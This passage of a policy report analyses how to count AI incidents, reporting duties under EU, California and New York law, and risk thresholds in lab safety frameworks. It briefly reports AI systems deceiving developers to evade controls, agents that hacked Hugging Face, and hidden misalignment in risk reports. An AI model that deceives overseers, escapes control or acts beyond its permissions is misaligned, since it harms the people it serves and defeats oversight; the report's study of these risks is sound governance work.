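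The larger count also looks far more precise than it is. If an analyst treated the 4,059 losses as independent, the forecast for the next five years at the same level of use would be 4,059, give or take 3%. A more realistic forecast is about 60 if no such fault occurs and thousands if one does. When causes arise independently and cause i hits mᵢ firms, the number of independent events that would give the same relative precision is roughly

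(Σ mᵢ)² / Σ mᵢ².

The effective number of independent observations can be estimated by squaring the total number of firms hit and dividing by the sum of the squared number of firms hit by each cause. If every cause hits one firm, this equals the number of causes. Here, one cause hit 4,000 firms and 59 others hit one each, so the result is 4,059² / (4,000² + 59), or 1.03. The whole record therefore gives about as much information as one independent observation for predicting how many firms will lose money.

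An incident tracker should group losses by their underlying cause. It should give each fault an identifier, link every affected firm's loss to it, and calculate frequency and severity by fault. It should also keep the individual losses, because people will disagree about what counts as one cause. For example, a defect that returns two years after its repair could be the same cause or a new one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists how to count recurring failures, and one model's failures across many deployments, as open questions.

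Existing databases don't group incidents consistently. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that some entries in the AI Incident Database describe a single harm, while others combine several related incidents because journalists covered them as one story. Grouping by news story may not match grouping by cause.

A tracker can group incidents only if it knows which model was involved. The reporting template proposed by Sidhu and colleagues requires the model's name and version, which would usually be enough to spot a shared fault. But a firm that buys software may not know which model runs inside it, and the model's developer may never hear of the loss. Among eleven developers' published safety frameworks, only Microsoft's and Nvidia's explicitly covered tracing outputs downstream. Developers often can't observe incidents involving models that anyone can download, so Matias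 and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that deploy a model.

### Harm, completeness, exposure and revisions

Each entry should give deaths, injuries and financial losses separately, so that readers can decide how to weigh them against each other. Each figure needs a low, a central and a high estimate. Even a wide range is far more useful than no number, because the tail index depends on orders of magnitude. If the faulty update actually cost $1.72 billion instead of $860 million, the five-year total would rise by 86%, but the count above every level in the table would stay the same. Sidhu and colleagues' template has fields for economic damage and the number of people affected, and the reporter can mark each as known, estimated or unknown. Both fields are optional, however, so an entry can be complete without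 any measure of size.

The tracker should also state the loss level above which it believes its record is complete. Suppose a publicity campaign brings in 60 more reports, all of losses below $100,000. The count doubles and the median falls from $0.3 million to $0.1 million, even though the incidents themselves have not changed. The rates of losses above $100,000 and above $1 million stay the same, so a tracker should publish rates above fixed levels.

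A second source can test whether a record is as complete as claimed. If insurers know of ten incidents above $1 million and the regulator's record contains eight of them, the regulator is probably catching about 80% of incidents that large. This works only if the two sources find incidents independently. Two databases that both rely on newspapers will share most of their entries and look more complete than they are.

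Developers could publish exposure every quarter, rather than with each incident, as the number of tasks or users broken down by model version and type of use. In the invented record, incidents more than triple in five years, and without the column for tasks, readers couldn't see that each task may have become safer. Sidhu and colleagues' template has no field for exposure, so a regulator that adopted it would have to get the figure elsewhere.

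Early estimates of harm are often wrong, so a tracker should keep every version of an estimate with its date. If the first estimate for the faulty update had been $90 million, a forecasting question about losses above $100 million might have resolved the wrong way, and the organisers would need both figures to score it again. Old estimates also help analysts adjust the figures for recent years. If first estimates in the past averaged half the final figure, an analyst would expect the $61 million in year 5 to grow to about $122 million. Without the old estimates, the analyst would conclude that year 5 was mild.

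Trackers also need to define dates. The European Commission's draft template includes an incident's end date, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that this could mean the day the company repaired the system or the day the harm stopped.

### Near misses in hospitals and aviation

Most safety incidents harm nobody. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares incident reporting in nine American industries and cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

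As with the accident pyramid, these shares can't be used to estimate how many disasters to expect. Near misses are more useful for estimating the probability of each step in a chain of failures. Suppose the payment company whose AI agent could destroy customer records logs 200 destructive changes, none of which did any harm. Tests stopped 180 of them, the monitoring system stopped 18, and the backup saved the data in the last two cases. The tests therefore miss about 10% of destructive changes, and the monitoring system misses about 10% of what reaches it. The company has learned very little about the backup, because two successes are consistent with a backup that fails three-quarters of the time, but it now knows that the backup is the safeguard to test. A near-miss report is useful for this purpose only if it names the safeguard that worked.

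Aviation has the best-known system for collecting reports of near misses. Since 1975 the Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million voluntary reports. NASA runs it on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use them to punish anyone. Wei and Heim credit these protections, and the FAA's early consultation with the industry, for much of the system's success.

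The American railway regulator copied the FAA's voluntary reporting system, also with NASA as administrator, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left. AI may resemble the railways more than aviation. Wei and Heim note that AI developers compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share technical details and have almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes. Harm from general-purpose AI also occurs across many industries. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted near-miss reporting system for AI.

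Incident trackers should count voluntary and compulsory reports separately. When staff come to trust a voluntary system, they file more reports even if the danger hasn't increased. Hospitals and airlines must report their most severe events to government agencies, and those compulsory reports are a better basis for calculating a rate.

### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

Four sets of rules now cover serious AI incidents:

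| Rule | What companies must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Serious incidents with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
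| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | A new state office, DIGIT | 72 hours |

In the EU, a "serious incident" is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses don't count. The two American laws apply to developers of the most advanced models. They cover death or injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also cover cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, even if no one is harmed. Foxxe Labs'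 *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* reports the 72-hour deadline, and Sidhu and colleagues describe the other American provisions.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), most reports go to the AI Office when one company built both the AI system and the general-purpose model behind it. The reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for products such as toys and medical devices, so Article 73 will probably produce few reports before then. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the changes, cites delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision.

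These rules have several faults for estimating a tail. None of the definitions sets a monetary threshold, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that the EU's terms have been broadly criticized by industry as vague. If companies interpret "serious harm to property" differently, nobody can tell above what loss the record is complete. The AI Act also divides the record. Article 73 requires companies to report only breaches of fundamental rights if the AI is in a medical device or if some other EU laws already require equivalent reports. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but deaths involving an AI medical device will be in a different register from deaths involving other AI systems.

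Reporting rules also treat the same event differently. OpenAI told the AI Office that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. California's officials considered the same incident below their threshold. Adding EU and California reports together would therefore mix two definitions. Even with the European reporting duty, the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many incidents there had been and where the EU had been affected, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

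The public will see little of this data. Under the AI Act, national authorities must keep the information they obtain confidential. The AI Office must publish its decisions on penalties and binding commitments, but the Act does not require it to publish incident reports. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, but from 2027 its emergency office will publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, her office announced that the state's new office would also report annually.

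California could publish how many separate causes exceeded each of several fixed levels of deaths and dollar losses, along with exposure. Readers could then rebuild most of the table above without learning any company's name, except perhaps after a disaster so large that everyone already knows which company was involved. A yearly total of incidents or losses would have all the problems of the invented record.

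### The case against heavier reporting

Reporting costs money, and companies often have to file the same facts several times. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes similar worries among European businesses, and notes that the Commission's draft guidance would give a company that uses an AI system 24 hours to tell the system's provider about a serious incident. Wei and Heim reply that agencies can share standards and connect their systems, and that a company can file a short first report and add details later, as Article 73 allows. Sidhu and colleagues want first reports to require only what a reporter can reasonably know, such as the system, the type of harm, its approximate size and suspected causes.

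Too many trivial reports could also hide the important ones. Wei and Heim accept this and want clear thresholds for mandatory reporting, with voluntary channels for everything else. Sidhu and colleagues leave the question open, because harms that look insignificant individually can be severe together.

Sampling would remove much of the conflict. Below the compulsory level, companies could report only the number of events, and investigators could examine a random few. If they examined 200 of 10,000 minor incidents and found the same failed safeguard in 20, the share in all 10,000 would be between about 6% and 14%. That is precise enough to decide whether the safeguard needs attention, at a fiftieth of the work. Incidents above the level should all get a full report, since a sample would probably miss the largest.

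Liability is the hardest objection to answer, because a company that reports an incident gives regulators and injured customers evidence against it. Failing to report under the AI Act can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Latham & Watkins, but a company may judge that not reporting would still cost less. The Commission's template for general-purpose models includes a statement that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), but customers can still sue. Some firms may keep fewer records so that a court has less to demand. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports cheaper to file and conflicts of interest easier to see.

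Wei and Heim would separate learning from punishment by having a regulator run the compulsory system for severe harm, while an agency without the power to punish could collect reports of near misses in confidence. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Compulsory reporting can also change behaviour. A study of American state laws found that requiring companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data even when the thief had also taken the key, and complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in states that closed this loophole.

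Those results concern stolen data, and nobody has measured whether reporting reduces harm from AI. Wei and Heim did not compare the costs of a reporting system with its benefits, and they acknowledge that other rules might achieve the same goals better. The case for recording size, cause and exposure is stronger than the case for requiring many more reports, because a few extra fields add little work to a report a company already has to file.

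## What a risk threshold should state

Regulators who know how often AI incidents exceed each level of harm can compare those rates with a limit only if the limit also gives a level of harm and a rate. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Most limits on AI give no number for probability and, at best, give one for severity.

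A limit can cap the expected harm per year, the chance of exceeding one level of harm, or the frequency of events at every level of harm. It can also be a capability threshold, which doesn't use probabilities and triggers safeguards when a model reaches a specified level of capability.

### Equal expected harm, different results

Suppose an AI driving system kills ten people every year in separate accidents. An AI system that controls a power grid has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 100,000 people. A factory system has the same yearly chance of causing an accident that kills 60.

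| | Driving | Grid | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 10 | 0.006 |
| Yearly chance of an event above 50 deaths | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Limit of one expected death a year | fails | fails | passes |
| Limit of a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of more than 50 deaths | passes | fails | fails |
| Frequency curve (explained below) | passes | fails | passes |

The driving and grid systems have the same expected harm, so any limit on expected harm would accept both or reject both. But the driving system's operator gets new evidence every year, while the grid system would probably run for a century without any sign of a problem.

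A limit on events above 50 deaths does separate them, but it treats 60 deaths and 100,000 deaths alike. The factory's owner could comply by reducing the accident's toll from 60 to 45. If the grid's owner reduced the disaster's toll from 100,000 to 1,000, the system would still miss the limit by as much as before. The limit doesn't restrict the driving system, which would need a separate limit on ordinary deaths.

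### When the average depends on an assumed worst case

An expected-harm limit has a worse problem when the tail is very heavy, because expected harm can be infinite. Suppose an AI model has a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing an event that kills more than 50 people, and deaths in such events follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.5, close to Clauset's estimate for wars. Expected deaths are then infinite unless the analyst assumes a largest possible event.

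| Assumed largest event | 1 million deaths | 200 million deaths | 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per event | 7,100 | 100,000 | 632,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.7 | 10 | 63 |
| Yearly chance of more than 100,000 deaths | 1 in 650,000 | 1 in 460,000 | 1 in 450,000 |

Under a limit of ten expected deaths a year, the model passes if the worst event could kill fewer than 200 million people and fails if it could kill more. No record of past incidents could establish that maximum, and a developer who wants to pass has a reason to argue for a lower one. Using a shadow mean makes the assumed maximum explicit, but the result still depends on it. The chance of more than 100,000 deaths is less sensitive, changing by less than half across the table.

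### Curves of frequency against deaths

Chemical and nuclear safety experts limit the frequency of accidents at several levels of harm at once. An F-N curve shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people, for each value of N. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 used such curves to compare reactors with dams, fires and aircraft crashes. Regulators can draw a limit on the same chart and require the whole curve to stay below it.

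Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Analysts often extend that point to a line,

F = 0.01/N,

on which an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. The last row of the first table uses this line from 50 deaths upwards. It allows an accident with 60 deaths once in 6,000 years, so the factory passes. It allows 100,000 deaths once in 10 million years, and the grid system exceeds that a thousandfold. If the regulator had kept only the original point at 50 deaths, the grid system would have passed.

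The Dutch guideline for industrial sites is steeper. It allows an accident that kills ten or more people at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills a hundred or more at most once in 10 million years, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer. Choosing the slope requires judging how much worse one large disaster is than many small ones with the same total deaths, and this judgement can't be derived from statistics.

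A frequency curve also limits expected harm without an estimate of the tail index. If a system is exactly on the British line from 50 deaths up to a largest event of H deaths, the expected yearly toll from accidents in that range is 0.01 × (1 + ln(H/50)). That is 0.11 deaths if H is one million and 0.20 if H is eight billion. In the Pareto example, the same change in the assumed worst case raised the expected toll ninetyfold.

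*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) describes a known flaw in this method. A system fails if its curve crosses the line at any point, even if it is far below the line elsewhere. A plant whose only danger is a 1-in-4,000 yearly chance of 50 deaths fails, although its expected toll is 0.0125 deaths a year. A system exactly on the line passes with an expected toll up to 16 times as high.

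An AI limit based on the curve also has to state whether it covers a single model, a developer or the whole industry. The British figure applies to one site, but a single AI model can run in every country at once. If 20 developers each stay just within a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is about 1 in 500 a year.

### Expected shortfall

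Banks had a similar problem with value at risk, the loss that a bank should exceed in only 1% of cases, because it doesn't indicate how large the losses beyond that point are. For market risk, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced it with expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. If Q(u) is the loss that a share u of years stays below, the expected shortfall beyond the quantile q is

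ES = 1/(1 − q) × ∫ Q(u) du, with u running from q to 1.

Over the worst 1% of years (q = 0.99), the expected shortfall is 10 deaths for the driving system, 1,000 for the grid system and 0.6 for the factory. Expected harm couldn't distinguish the driving system from the grid, and the chance of exceeding 50 deaths couldn't distinguish the grid from the factory, but expected shortfall distinguishes both pairs.

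Expected shortfall is a remedy only when the tail has a finite mean. For a Pareto distribution, it equals the quantile multiplied by α/(α − 1) when α > 1, and is infinite otherwise. In the Pareto example above, all of the harm falls within the worst 1% of years, so the expected shortfall is 100 times the expected harm. It ranges from about 70 to 6,300 deaths, depending on the assumed largest event. For disasters rarer than the chosen quantile, expected shortfall is therefore as sensitive to that assumption as expected harm is.

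The median loss beyond the quantile is always finite, unlike the mean (expected shortfall), but limiting it amounts to setting another single exceedance limit, because the median of the worst 1% of years is the loss that one year in 200 exceeds. Expected shortfall suits financial losses capped by contract, since the largest possible loss is known, but for deaths, exceedance limits at several levels are safer.

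### Harm levels in American and European rules

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same levels of harm. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

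The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, requires the harm to come from a single incident and to happen in one of three ways. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. The driving system's ten separate deaths a year would therefore not count, however long they continued. A seriously injured person counts the same as one who dies.

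Neither law gives a probability. "Foreseeable and material" could describe a 1-in-100 chance or a 1-in-100,000 chance, and that difference matters far more than whether the harm level is 50 or 100 deaths. An earlier version of the RAISE Act set the level at 100 deaths or serious injuries and prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The amended text lowers the harm level but lets developers decide how much risk is too much. Instead of the prohibition, it requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

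Both laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic said in December 2026 that some of the Claude models that advanced the state of the art that year were trained with fewer, so they would fall outside the definition.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models doesn't set a numerical limit either. Developers who sign it must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that their model hasn't reached. They must base the tiers on capabilities, and may add estimates of risk. They must also allow a safety margin and explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

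### What the laboratories' frameworks state

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and none described a process for choosing one. The researchers took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so low scores were to be expected. They assessed only written commitments, and most of the researchers work for SaferAI, which helped to write the framework that came third. But the finding that no company stated a probability doesn't depend on how they weighted the scores.

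| Document | People harmed | Damage | Highest accepted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | None stated |
| xAI's framework, for misuse | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion | None stated |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None stated |
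| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | None stated |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No general figure | No general figure | None stated |

Besides the Preparedness Framework, which Stelling and colleagues assessed, OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU code. In it, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and considers both when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but it doesn't publish the highest probability it would accept. The framework's tiers describe capabilities. For instance, a model reaches the top cyber tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The level of damage that counts as severe harm differs at least a hundredfold between the two frameworks.

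Anthropic has changed its policy more. Earlier versions committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer pauses and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

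For each capability threshold, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic declines to adopt any legal definition of catastrophic risk in the policy and handles them in separate documents. For new biological and chemical weapons, the policy's benchmark is an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The company now also publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, states its main claims about misaligned models in words, such as that expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". Readers could reasonably take "very unlikely" to mean anything from 5% to one in a million.

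CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks in November 2026 to strengthen safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The delay shows that a company can act on a risk without a numerical limit. But outsiders can't tell what level of risk led to the delay, or whether Anthropic would apply the same standard to its next model.

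### The case for capability thresholds

Companies use capability thresholds because they can test them now. A laboratory can find out within weeks whether a model can complete a simulated attack on a company network, without a tail index or a record of past disasters. It can also act before anyone is hurt. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but points out that it avoids the compounding uncertainties of likelihood estimates.

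The proxy is imperfect because the same capability can produce very different amounts of harm. If ten times as many criminals use a model, the risk may rise tenfold with no change in any test score. Stelling and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 companies barely tracked outside factors such as attackers' abilities.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first state how much risk it accepts, for example that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. It would use that limit to choose capability thresholds, then base its decisions mainly on those. They think that risk thresholds are more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, and that regulators should eventually set them.

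For example, suppose a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people. Suppose also that 20 groups attempt such an attack each year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. The model may then raise each group's chance to about six in a million, so the capability threshold should be a sixfold improvement in tests. If safeguards keep nine in ten groups from using the model, the threshold can rise to 51-fold. If there are 200 groups and no effective safeguards, it falls to 1.5-fold.

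These inputs are guesses, and scenario models can improve them only to a limited extent. But the calculation shows when the threshold has to change. A company that had only the capability threshold would have no reason to revisit it if the number of attackers rose from 20 to 200.

The calculation also needs a fixed point of comparison. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological and chemical weapons to that of the tools available in 2021. Stelling and colleagues found that the versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies they reviewed also had clauses that let the companies take competitors' practices into account. Raman and colleagues call comparison with other recent models a slippery slope. If a standard allows each release to be 10% riskier than the one before, the risk can be almost 11 times as high after 25 releases that all meet the standard.

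### Are the probabilities too uncertain to bind anyone?

The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the probabilities well enough. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad plausible range instead of a clear line. Their warning is supported by the 2022 tournament, where experts and superforecasters differed eightfold in their estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction. A binding limit could also make the problem worse if companies choose assumptions that let them pass.

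This is a good argument against treating any one estimate as a measurement, but a weaker one against stating a limit, because a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk whether or not it writes the number down. Stelling and colleagues add that a stated tolerance lets outsiders notice when a company relaxes its standards. Estimates are also less uncertain for smaller harms, because forecasters can draw on many past events to estimate the chance of $10 million in losses but on none to estimate the chance of a billion deaths.

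### Confidence and the burden of proof

A limit can take uncertainty into account if it specifies which part of the estimate has to be below it. Raman and colleagues describe two options for the effect of a model, comparing either the mean or the upper end of the confidence interval with the threshold. Suppose the limit is a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, and two analysts both give a median estimate of 1 in 100,000. One is uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction (one standard deviation), and the other by a factor of ten. If their uncertainty is lognormal, the results are:

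| Uncertainty | Median | Mean | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of three | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 52,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Factor of ten | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 7,100 | 1 in 2,300 |

Both analysts' estimates pass if the rule uses the median. If it uses the mean or the upper limit, only the more certain analyst's estimate passes, so a developer has a reason to gather better evidence. The median gives no such reason, and a rule that doesn't specify any of them leaves the choice to whoever writes the assessment. (The upper limit isn't always stricter. Once the uncertainty exceeds a factor of about 27, the mean is higher.)

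A limit should also state who has the burden of proof. Suppose a safeguard must stop at least 99% of attempts to get round it, and testers make 100 attempts that all fail. By the 3/n rule, the true success rate of such attempts could still be as high as 3%. If the developer has to show that the safeguard meets the standard, it must keep testing until about 300 attempts in a row have failed. If a regulator has to show that the safeguard falls short, the developer can release the model on the same evidence, or without testing at all.

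OpenAI has already taken on part of this burden by treating models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. Similarly, Raman and colleagues recommend requiring a larger sample before accepting a test result whose confidence interval overlaps the limit.

Putting the burden of proof on developers delays some safe models. For the rarest disasters, developers also can't rely on a clean record, because it would take about 30,000 years to demonstrate a yearly chance below 1 in 10,000. They would instead have to use capability tests to show that the model can't do something that every known route to the disaster requires. A limit could therefore require incident rates for levels of harm that occur often enough to count, and capability tests backed by a scenario model for higher levels.

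Such a limit might state that, over twelve months and with safeguards in place, a model must not add more than 1 in 10,000 to the chance of an event that kills more than 50 people, or more than 1 in a million to the chance of one that kills more than 5,000. The developer would have to show this with 95% confidence, using a fixed baseline, and an independent reviewer would judge the evidence. If the evidence was inconclusive, the developer would have to add safeguards or wait. These numbers are placeholders. Choosing the real ones means deciding how much danger other people should have to accept, which is a reason for regulators to set them instead of the companies that profit from the models.
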